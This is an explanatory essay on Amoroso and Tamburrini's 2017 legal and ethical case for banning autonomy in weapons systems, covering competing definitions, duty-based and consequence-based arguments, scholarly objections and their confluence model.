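# Amoroso and Tamburrini's ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems

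## The 2017 article and what it counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. In 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban on such weapons. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In December 2016, after three years of informal meetings, the CCW states agreed to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. A shortage of funds forced the cancellation of its first session, planned for August 2017, so the group met only once that year, in November.

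The Italian academics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini published *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* in *Global Jurist*, online on 22 September 2017 and in volume 18, issue 1, the following year. Amoroso was professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, and Tamburrini was professor of philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) set out to strengthen the case for a ban, and they offered the result to campaigners as "a valuable argumentative tool". (Quotations here come from the open version they posted, which predates peer review.) Tamburrini also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and the article draws on the committee's memorandum on threats to global security. The article is advocacy as well as scholarship, but it discusses the limits of its own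 side's arguments at greater length than advocacy usually does.

### The problem of combining the arguments

Supporters of a ban make two kinds of argument, which rest on different premises. Duty-based (deontological) arguments start from what people owe one another, whatever the overall results. They appeal to the duties of military commanders and the rights of people in the line of fire. The article examines three arguments of this kind, about compliance with the laws of war, accountability and human dignity. Consequence-based (consequentialist) arguments depend only on expected results, and concern whether people would fare better if states prohibited these weapons or permitted them.

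Arguments from consequences can conflict with arguments from duties owed to victims. Suppose an autonomous weapon hits enemy soldiers more accurately than human troops would, spares more bystanders, and upsets no balance of power. If only results matter, a ban on this weapon is hard to defend. But if people have a right not to be killed because a machine selected them, its accuracy is irrelevant. A swarm of drones that destroys only unoccupied infrastructure kills nobody, so duties to victims give no ground for objecting to it, yet it might destabilise a whole region. An advocate who simply combines both kinds of argument therefore relies on premises that lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

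Campaigners who wanted to ban only lethal autonomous weapons could drop the argument from consequences and so avoid any conflict between it and duty-based arguments. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want to ban weapons that threaten peace without killing anyone directly, so they need both kinds of argument and a rule for when the two conflict. Under their rule, the confluence model, duty-based arguments take priority wherever they apply, and the remaining cases depend on consequences.

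The same division runs through international law. On the side of duties stand three bodies of rules:

- International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs how wars are fought. It includes the duties of distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution (take feasible steps to reduce that harm).
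- International human rights law protects the right to life. It matters most where there is no armed conflict, as when police quell a riot or guards watch a border, and there it permits killing only under much stricter conditions.
- International criminal law makes individual people answerable for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The main legal basis for consequence-based arguments is the UN Charter. It makes international peace and security a purpose of the UN and prohibits states from using force against one another, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

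### Two definitions of autonomy

These arguments depend on which weapons count as autonomous, and in 2017 two governments gave very different answers. A 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of working out for itself how to achieve the desired result. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that hardly any existing weapon meets this condition, and that nobody can make an educated guess about when one will, unless "understanding" is given a technical sense far from ordinary usage. They were judging the machines of 2017, but later software that acts on loosely worded orders would not settle the matter, since people would still dispute whether it understood the orders.

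The US Department of Defense required much less. Under its Directive 3000.09 of 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross used a largely overlapping definition, based on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

The choice between the two conditions matters a good deal to diplomacy, because a state that prefers the British one has a ready reason to call regulation premature. Tamburrini (2017) compared them in a January 2017 lecture, *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which covered much of the same material as the article. Autonomous weapons already exist under the American condition, whereas under the British one the Geneva talks had dealt only with futuristic weapons. The British delegation told the 2016 meeting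 that such weapons "do not, and may never, exist", and the article lists eight other states, including France, Germany and Japan, that also set conditions strict enough to deny that any existed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt the American definition as a precaution, without claiming that it captures what autonomy really is. If the British condition governed the talks, regulation would have to wait for a technology that might arrive at any time or never. A compromise between the two definitions would need a non-arbitrary line somewhere between a machine that recognises a rocket in flight and one with the skills of an infantryman in a crowded city. They think drawing that line would resemble the long and possibly endless philosophical dispute over what intelligence is, and a treaty cannot wait for such a dispute to end.

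Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that the American definition is unsatisfactory in one respect. It puts a purely defensive rocket interceptor in the same class as a future weapon that would roam a city and tell active fighters from civilians and from the wounded. This problem is tolerable because they do not condemn a weapon merely for meeting the definition, and they go on to let some autonomous weapons operate freely. But the broad definition does make "a ban on autonomous weapons" a misleading slogan for their proposal, and it could understandably alarm a government that relies on missile defence.

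### Three weapons put to the test

The article applies the American definition to three existing weapons, taking its technical details mostly from trade and manufacturers' websites.

Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets. Operators specify in advance the area it should protect. The system detects a launch, tracks the rocket, calculates from its trajectory whether it threatens that area, and fires an interceptor only if it does. An operator can in principle override the decision to fire, but has only split seconds to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that operators will usually be unwilling, and often unable, to contest the system's assessment, so that in practice it runs autonomously, whatever the manual provides. Strictly, the classification does not depend on this inference. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon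 systems* (2023) reproduces the current definition, which expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input. The system's speed instead affects how much use an operator can make of the veto.

The British Brimstone, an air-launched missile for attacking ground targets, has two modes. In laser-guided mode, a person picks out the specific target. In fire-and-forget mode, the missile carries targeting data that define an area, where it searches for armoured enemy vehicles, selects among them and attacks without further human involvement. Operators choose the mode based on factors such as whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini count Brimstone as autonomous only in fire-and-forget mode.

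This is the most disputable of their three readings. The Pentagon's own text, as DefenseScoop reported it, lists "fire and forget" munitions as *semi*-autonomous, a class meant for weapons that strike only targets or target groups an operator has chosen. Much then depends on what counts as choosing. A crew that spots a column of tanks and sends the missile after it has arguably chosen a target group, but a crew that only marks out an area and leaves the missile to find any tanks there arguably has not. The American definition is far easier to apply than the British one, but it also leaves some cases unclear.

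The Super aEgis II is a fixed gun platform made by the South Korean company DoDAAM to assist or replace sentries along the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. In unsupervised mode, it identifies and tracks intruders and fires, or holds fire, without human intervention. In supervised mode, it still identifies and tracks them, but a person must judge the case and give the command to shoot. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the supervised version as a decision aid joined to a remote-controlled gun. Switching modes therefore changes whether the gun counts as an autonomous weapon, although most of the machine's work is the same in both. This is awkward for a treaty, since an inspector could not tell from the hardware which kind of weapon it was.

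Other differences between weapons do not affect whether they count as autonomous under this definition. These include mobility (the sentry stays in place, while the missile flies), purpose (the sentry defends, while the missile attacks), and the abilities needed to recognise a target, which are quite different for a rocket and a person.

### What has happened to the definitions since

The American definition has barely changed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) received only administrative changes in May 2017, so the wording that Amoroso and Tamburrini used was in force when they published. The version issued in January 2023 kept the definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator", while defining an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023). *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human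 judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the United States has preferred to "meaningful human control".

Larger changes may follow. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. A week after the order, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

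Britain has moved further from its earlier position. Its revised doctrine of 2017 kept the idea of "higher-level intent", but the ministry now acknowledged that its definition differed from those of other states, according to *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons. A concept note the next year showed what Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) called "some welcome flexibility", probably in response to pressure from campaigners and a House of Lords committee. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, as Watts told a later Lords inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Watts recommended keeping "higher level intent" out of any future definition because it set a technical standard that machines might never meet and differed from other states' usage.

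Ministers' language has also shifted, though not all the way. In 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge said that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is close to the American list of functions. In the same answer, reported by Forces News, he said that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. How much this assurance rules out depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, suspected that the ministry was using the strict definition when it made a similar promise. If so, it was promising not to build something that would need a highly sophisticated AI of the future.

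### From defining autonomy to asking for control

By 2017 many people in the debate had begun to lose interest in sorting weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous, and asked instead how much control humans should keep. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper criticising the British doctrine, and it spread quickly. By 2014 Human Rights Watch included "without meaningful human intervention" in its definition of autonomous weapons, and a 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

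Once the definition of an autonomous weapon includes a lack of human control, the campaign for a ban and the campaign for human control largely coincide. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a stricter reading of "meaningful" therefore brings a larger number of lethal weapons under the ban. They also recognize that the shift to control started a new dispute over wording. Tamburrini had listed readings that ranged from proper programming and testing, the laxest, to human deliberation over each attack. Still, asking about control suits their purposes better than asking about autonomy, because it allows different answers for Iron Dome and for a border gun without first deciding what autonomy is.

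Some scholars had wondered whether customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, was coming to require meaningful human control. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for such a rule was bound to fail in 2017. Little more than two dozen states had expressly endorsed meaningful human control, which showed at most the opinion of one group. Most of those states could not have built autonomous weapons in the foreseeable future, and the views of states that a rule would specially affect carry more weight as evidence of custom. The notable exception was the United Kingdom, whose government had declared that its weapons would "always be under human control", though this committed it to little, given what it then meant by an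 autonomous weapon. The states also disagreed about what the requirement would involve, so it was unclear what rule they could be said to accept.

Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that people had been asking the wrong question. They propose to infer the requirement of meaningful human control from humanitarian law, criminal law and human rights law, which already bind states. If a commander already has duties that a machine cannot discharge on the commander's behalf, it does not matter how many delegations in Geneva have endorsed a new phrase. The disagreement about content is harder to resolve, because governments that cannot agree on what meaningful human control involves may not agree any better on what their old treaties imply about it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the considerations that establish the requirement also indicate how much control each weapon needs. This reply relies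 heavily on those considerations, and mostly on the duty-based ones.

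## Three arguments from duties and rights: the laws of war, accountability and dignity

The three duty-based arguments depend to different degrees on the state of technology. The argument from the laws of war would no longer apply if machines became good enough at identifying whom they may lawfully attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the arguments from accountability and dignity would still hold, although if a machine never made mistakes, there would be no war crimes for anyone to answer for.

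### The laws of war

Commanders must respect distinction, proportionality and precaution in every attack. This requires judging context at least as well as a competent and conscientious soldier would. Machines cannot do this in many battlefield situations and will not be able to for the foreseeable future. So a commander who leaves the decision to a machine in those situations breaches a personal duty.

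Distinction depends on people's conduct and physical condition as well as their clothes. Civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A weapon would have to interpret postures, gestures and expressions, and recognise when someone was faking. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that men in many parts of the world carry weapons as a matter of honour. He adds that a gravely wounded soldier lying alone looks much like one lying in ambush, and that a crippled warship may have the same radar profile as a working one. Precaution is no easier, because what counts as a "feasible" step to protect civilians varies with the circumstances.

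Proportionality is difficult to judge because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine a commander choosing between two options. Option A would bring a substantial military advantage but would probably kill many civilians. Option B would hurt the enemy less and would probably harm no civilians. The commander judges A proportionate but rejects it, because the commander knows the troops well and expects the civilian deaths to damage their morale badly enough to endanger the campaign. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no foreseeable machine could gauge the soldiers' state of mind or its strategic effects, so a commander who delegated the choice would fail in a duty of command.

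The example supports the argument less well than they suggest. If A really is proportionate, a machine that chose it would have obeyed the rule and made only a strategic mistake. The rule counts only "concrete and direct" advantage, and a gradual loss of fighting spirit hardly qualifies. This weakens the possible reply that damage to morale reduces A's advantage, so that a machine unable to consider morale would misjudge proportionality. The example does show that good commanders sometimes hold back for reasons the law does not provide.

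The roboticist Ronald Arkin starts instead from how soldiers behave. He cites the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq to argue that people are rather bad at obeying the laws of war. A robot need not protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. Arkin therefore thinks that machines may come to comply better than soldiers do, and that they should be judged against how real soldiers perform. But he named superior target discrimination among the "daunting problems" that engineers would first have to solve.

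Sparrow accepts that machines might prove more reliable than people within a marked-out area, since few civilian vessels operate where submarines fight, and tanks, artillery and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. But he rejects Arkin's standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. Because soldiers can comply, others may demand perfect compliance from them, even though they seldom achieve it.

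This reply is weaker when applied to honest mistakes. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians outright, but it requires only feasible precautions against accidental harm, which every existing weapon sometimes causes. If a machine reliably killed fewer bystanders than the alternative, the duty of precaution would start to favour using it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who passes up a more precise and tightly constrained AI system for a less discriminating human process may also have dirty hands.

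Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) gives a better answer to Arkin, who compared machines only with unaided soldiers. Even if machines outperform soldiers on average, they will make some mistakes that a person would catch at once. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine checked by a person might therefore do better than either alone, and if so, the duty of precaution favours using them together.

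Machine perception has improved since 2017. The article quoted a 2011 remark that drones "cannot distinguish a sleeping dog from a bush, even at high noon", a distinction that ordinary image-recognition software has long been able to make. But according to Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, many states acknowledge that it is still hard to train a system for legally difficult cases, such as recognising people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. Accuracy figures come from samples of data, which are a poor guide to a new battlefield, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. Statistics on human targeting errors are also lacking, so nobody can yet make Arkin's comparison properly.

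Bo also gives a reason to doubt that a human check always helps. Lavender, a system that Israel has used, proposes people as targets for human approval. One source told the magazine +972 that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was male. Such a check would catch glaring errors but not much else, so the 2021 argument depends on people having the time and information to disagree with the machine.

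Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that this first argument cannot support a permanent ban, because machines may eventually meet the legal standard, though nobody can say when. The argument supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons in settings where distinction and proportionality pose serious problems, and they cite Arkin himself in support. The concession matters more now than it did in 2017, because forecasts of what computers cannot do have held up poorly.

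### Accountability

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known early version of the accountability argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version begins with the principle that individuals must answer for war crimes. Commanders and operators also have a moral duty to answer for what they do. Autonomous weapons will sometimes do things that would be war crimes if a person did them. A machine cannot be guilty, and in many of these cases no human will be guilty either. States that deploy such weapons therefore defeat the principle.

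To show how guilt can disappear, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an autonomous aircraft that is supposed to tell military buildings from civilian ones. In testing, it fails to recognise civilian buildings with certain visual features in 5% of cases. Four people then behave badly:

- The programmer releases the software despite the failure rate.
- The manufacturer, wanting the government to buy the aircraft, falsifies the rate to 0.5%.
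- The Secretary of Defense does not mention the failure rate to the unit that receives the aircraft, and only recommends great caution near civilian buildings.
- The commander reads that advice liberally and sends the aircraft over a sparsely populated area.

The aircraft bombs a hospital. Each of the four contributed to the deaths and deserves blame for something, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to convict any of them of a war crime. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

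The hospital case is not a very strong argument against autonomy in particular. A manufacturer could also fake the test results for an ordinary guided missile, and either fraud would be punishable as such. Crootof (2016) adds in *War Torts* that courts regularly work out which of several people caused a harm. Her own account of the gap relies on the mental element of the crime, which is a more serious obstacle.

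A war crime requires a person to act wilfully, which usually means with intent or recklessness (foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk). The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it controversial whether recklessness is enough. Someone who programs a weapon to massacre villagers is guilty of a war crime, and so, on Crootof's account, is someone who recklessly releases an undiscriminating weapon in a city. But if everyone acts in good faith and the weapon does something that even its designers cannot explain, no one has the guilty mind needed for a conviction.

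Command responsibility does not fill the accountability gap. The doctrine makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. As Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out, a robot lacks the mental state needed for a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent. A commander also cannot punish a machine, or call off an attack that is over before anyone can react.

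The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that human soldiers leave the same accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, whoever was inside. In his view, autonomous weapons raise a special problem only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify targets less often. Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She suggests that militaries may use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process, and that AI makes it harder to assign responsibility because it adds more people and steps. Heller's point still somewhat weakens the accountability argument, because Amoroso and Tamburrini must show that autonomy widens the gap. When Bo wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system, so how much autonomy widens the gap, if at all, is a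 matter of prediction.

#### Should the state pay instead?

Crootof would leave the gap in criminal law open, because she doesn't think anyone should go to prison when nobody acted wilfully. Her remedy comes from domestic tort law, which makes people compensate those they injure, whether or not they committed a crime. A state would be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war by its forces or weapons. She argues for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. States can afford to compensate victims, and because they decide which weapons to buy, liability might also make them more careful.

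Crootof's main precedent is Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The crew authorised it to fire despite data suggesting that the plane was no threat, and all 290 people on board died. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof infers that states may accept a duty to pay if it carries no accusation of crime. A later article with the same short title, *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), addresses civilian harm that is unintended and breaks no law, for which nobody is currently liable.

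Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace punishment. Criminal law deters individuals and gives offenders what they deserve, whereas state responsibility mostly repairs damage. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that men commit international crimes, not "abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing those men. This is a good reason not to let states pay compensation to avoid prosecutions. It is less clearly an answer to Crootof. She wants liability to complement criminal law and would still prosecute anyone who acts wilfully, and in her hard case there is no offender to deter or punish.

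Crootof also doubts meaningful human control, the remedy that Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer. Even when an operator has good information, proper training and a well-tested weapon, the weapon may still cause a serious violation. With meaningful human control, the court would know who was in charge, but that person would lack a guilty mind. Control can reduce the number of such cases, and it makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it cannot guarantee that someone will be guilty of each violation.

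#### What a commander controls

Another way to close the gap is to argue that commanders are responsible after all. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a machine's targeting decision is always morally flawed just because a machine made it. Burri says that a conscientious commander would deploy autonomous weapons only where the weapons can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and that a commander who deploys them elsewhere is to blame for the result.

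The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can control an outcome through an order without choosing each target or foreseeing each step. A commander controls whether a village burns, for example, if there is an order that would lead to its burning in all relevantly similar situations, and if without that order the village would survive in all of them. Himmelreich calls this "robust tracking control", and a commander can have it over a machine as well as over a platoon.

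Amoroso and Tamburrini answer both by arguing that a commander who relies on this kind of control must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school, or civilians may walk into an empty field. If the weapon then kills civilians, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have known they would be there.

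That answer limits Burri's and Himmelreich's proposals more than it refutes them. Himmelreich writes about moral responsibility and deliberately sets aside the question of knowledge. Burri could say that a commander who cannot predict nine hours of a changing battlefield should not launch the weapon, and is responsible if they do. The commander who escapes blame would then be one who had good reason to be confident but was unlucky, much like Heller's soldier. Amoroso and Tamburrini's point is strongest against long missions in crowded places and has little force against a short mission over open sea.

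Philosophers still disagree about this. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without appealing to total casualties, and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that militaries can use such systems to extend human will while keeping people responsible. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but accept some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions.

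### Human dignity

The dignity argument is the most ambitious, because it would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish two versions of it.

The philosopher Peter Asaro proposed one version of the dignity argument in 2012, based on the attacker's duty. He argued that killing is justifiable only if it is not arbitrary, which requires the killer to act on "a considered and informed decision". Only a human can make such a decision, because only a human fully appreciates the value of a life and what its loss means. A machine that decides to kill without human judgement therefore kills arbitrarily, even when it picks a lawful target.

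The other version of the dignity argument concerns the victim's rights and comes from Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns argues that anyone who decides whether to kill a person owes it to that person to see a whole and unique human being. An autonomous weapon applies rules that its programmers wrote in advance or that it extracted from past data, so the person it targets cannot appeal to anyone's humanity or hope that someone will change their mind.

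Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves describe dignity as "open-textured", meaning that nobody has fixed its limits in advance, and they cite a critical chapter by the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher on whether autonomous weapons threaten it at all. This vagueness is a difficulty because almost any way of killing people in war can seem undignified. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity must therefore identify something wrong with them that is not also wrong with weapons armies already use.

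Long-range weapons are hard to reconcile with Heyns's version. Sparrow observes that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually has no idea who is there. The people there also cannot plead with the officer. The same is true of artillery crews who shell a distant position. If the victim's right is to face someone who could relent, much of modern warfare violates it.

Asaro's version handles the case of artillery better, because somebody did decide to hit that place at that time. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and its defenders can say that this officer's decision was considered and informed, and that the machine is only a tool for carrying it out. Asaro would have to reply that the decision must concern the particular attack, and that authorising a machine to kill whoever fits a description is not enough. This reply is defensible, but it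 also counts against mines, since a mine kills whoever treads on it. Sparrow accepts that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, so an opponent of autonomous weapons can accept that result.

Burri objects to the dignity argument that a robot attacking an enemy soldier as its algorithms direct is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate, and leaves out the moral weight of taking or sparing a life. A simpler reply is that a person who releases a lion among prisoners does wrong even if the lion is innocent, so the complaint about dignity is best directed at the people who deploy the weapon. But this again raises the question of whether they can show their victims enough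 respect by deciding carefully when to launch.

Sparrow's own solution is that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the enemy no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends on shared understandings. Surveys have found widespread hostility to letting robots kill, and he takes this as evidence that people already see it as disrespectful. This explains why autonomous weapons might be worse than artillery, but it also makes the argument depend on public opinion, so the argument would weaken if people grew used to the weapons.

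In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell compares autonomous killing to the mechanised slaughter of cattle. She argues that even a psychologically impaired human killer shows the victim more respect than a machine can, because the killer also has dignity. This is hard to believe of a soldier who kills out of hatred. A more persuasive point, which Amoroso and Tamburrini mention in a footnote, is that people sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. A machine that always used all the force the law allows would kill some of those people. But that is a claim about results, and Arkin would reply that soldiers also kill people in anger or panic.

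By 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini had a fairly modest reading of the dignity requirement, under which human control should ensure that life-and-death decisions can be traced to human intentions. They allowed that some limited forms of autonomous targeting meet this condition. An unsupervised weapon searching a city for hours would not meet it.

### Where there are no people to wrong

All three arguments concern what people in a war owe one another. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the arguments therefore give no reason to prohibit a drone swarm that destroys only unoccupied infrastructure, a duel between autonomous submarines with nobody in range, or a strike on military communication satellites.

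## The argument from peace and security, and the rule for combining the arguments

If a weapon attacks only machines and empty buildings, any case against it has to rest on its wider consequences. Amoroso and Tamburrini assess those consequences by comparing two rules that all states might adopt, one permitting autonomous weapons and the other prohibiting them. They rely on each rule's expected results because the autonomous weapons of 2017 were too simple to show what more capable ones would do.

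### Effects on and off the battlefield

Whether the consequences favour autonomous weapons depends largely on which ones are counted. Tamburrini (2016), in *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, had already separated narrow consequence-based arguments, based only on what happens on the battlefield, from wide ones, which also cover effects on peace and stability. The narrow arguments mostly favour the weapons. If Arkin is right that machines could aim better than soldiers and fire less readily, fewer soldiers on both sides and fewer bystanders should die.

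This calculation assumes that the weapons change nothing off the battlefield. If they halved the deaths in each war, but governments equipped with them started three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half, even though the weapons performed as promised. Nobody knows either number, but the narrow argument works only if the number of wars stays roughly the same.

Amoroso and Tamburrini expect autonomous weapons to threaten peace and security, and they take most of their reasons from the memorandum by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. States would acquire the weapons because their rivals had them, which would start a new arms race. A government that risked few soldiers would have less reason to avoid war. Opposing machines might react to each other in ways that neither side intended, too fast for commanders to stop them, and a cyberattack might start a conflict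 nobody wanted. Weapons left to patrol after a war could keep the area a battlefield for years. Terrorists and dictators might also obtain them. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would obey.

The most serious danger concerns nuclear weapons. Under mutually assured destruction, each nuclear power refrains from striking first because the other would still be able to retaliate. Large swarms of autonomous weapons flying at supersonic or hypersonic speed might destroy an arsenal before its owner could use it. Each side would then have reason to strike first and to fear that the other was about to.

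Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that these dangers outweigh the lives saved in particular battles, so prohibition is the better rule. But they do not estimate how likely any of the dangers is, or how much autonomy adds to it. They could reply that precision is unnecessary when the stakes are so unequal. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an extra one-in-10,000 chance of it each year would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, a large number to weigh against the lives saved by better aim. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on autonomous weapons raising the risk overall. If they also protected nuclear forces from attack, they might lower it. The reply also depends on states obeying the prohibition, and a ban that only some of them obeyed could have quite different results.

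### Turning the dangers into a legal argument

Amoroso (2017) points out in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons* that campaigners often say autonomous weapons threaten international peace, but that lawyers had seldom explained the legal issue. The relevant rules are in the UN Charter, because the laws of war do not determine whether a state may use force at all.

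The legal scholar Markus Wagner objects that these rules apply regardless of which weapons a state uses. If state A sends a swarm of autonomous drones against state B, the attack is lawful or unlawful for the same reasons as an attack by piloted bombers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this, but reply that the law of peace and security covers more than the lawfulness of individual attacks. A 1984 UN declaration on the right of peoples to peace calls for states' policies to be "directed towards the elimination of the threat of war", and the main purpose of the UN Charter is to keep the peace. Permitting autonomous weapons can therefore conflict with the law if it makes war more likely, even though no particular attack is unlawful because of the weapon used.

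This reply supports negotiating a ban more strongly than it supports the claim that states already break the law by buying the weapons. General Assembly declarations do not normally bind states, and the Charter's statement of purposes does not specify which armaments defeat those purposes. If every destabilising policy were illegal, many ordinary arms programmes would be illegal too.

### Fewer coffins, easier wars

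Amoroso and Tamburrini develop one of the dangers at length because it leads back to the UN Charter's prohibition on using force. In democracies, voters are angered when soldiers come home in "flag-draped coffins", which gives parliaments a reason to supervise how the government uses its war powers. This sometimes stops a government from starting an illegal war, even if nobody in parliament was thinking about international law. If robots replace soldiers, the public will care less, parliaments will supervise less, and governments will use force unlawfully more often. The argument does not need the disputed theory that democracies are inherently peaceful. Austria made much the same point at the Geneva talks in 2014, and China later raised a similar concern.

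Their example is Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack the Assad regime, apparently because the public and members of parliament disapproved. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the attack would arguably have been illegal. The episode suggests that democratic opposition can stop a war. But the governments were considering air and sea strikes without ground troops, so fear of military casualties can hardly have been the only reason for the opposition. If people opposed even a war that put few of their own soldiers at risk, some of that restraint might remain once armies use robots.

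Libya in 2011 is a better example. The Obama administration argued that its operations there did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger. The low risk to soldiers therefore weakened a legal check on the president as well as a political one.

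Crootof (2015), in *War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots*, asks how increasingly autonomous weapons might affect the constitutional war power in the United States. She opposes banning them but expects them to concentrate that power further in the president's hands. Presidents, she writes, "will be more willing to engage in humanitarian interventions", and frequent interventions might in time create a new exception to the ban on using force. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that other states would accept such an exception, since many of them regard American-led interventions with great suspicion. Without the exception, an intervention that the Security Council has not authorised remains illegal, so they rewrite her sentence to say that presidents will be more willing to violate the UN Charter. They largely share her expectation that autonomous weapons would make intervention easier, and disagree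 with her mainly about whether this would be good.

Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, and nobody in this debate proposes to ban them all. Amoroso answers that drones depend on radio links, which an enemy can jam and which use a lot of satellite bandwidth, and that waiting for a distant pilot slows them down. Autonomy removes these limits and so makes large-scale robotic attacks practical. This is a plausible reason to expect autonomous weapons to have a bigger effect, though the difference is one of degree.

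Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that the wide argument has two limits. Export controls, under a treaty or a Security Council resolution, might keep the weapons away from terrorists and repressive governments without a general ban. And many autonomous weapons are not destabilising, including rocket interceptors and, in their view, sentry guns on a border, so states could prohibit only the aggressive and destabilising uses. Taken by itself, the wide argument therefore supports much less than a comprehensive ban, and would allow even lethal machines if they were accurate and upset no balance of power.

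### The two rules of the confluence model

Amoroso and Tamburrini cannot accept that last result, so they need a way to stop the argument from consequences before it gets there. Their confluence model consists of two rules:

- **Priority rule.** The conclusions of duty-based arguments against autonomous weapons "cannot be overridden in any circumstance in which they are applicable".
- **Default rule.** "[A]pply consequentialist arguments against AWS whenever deontological arguments are inapplicable" (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems).

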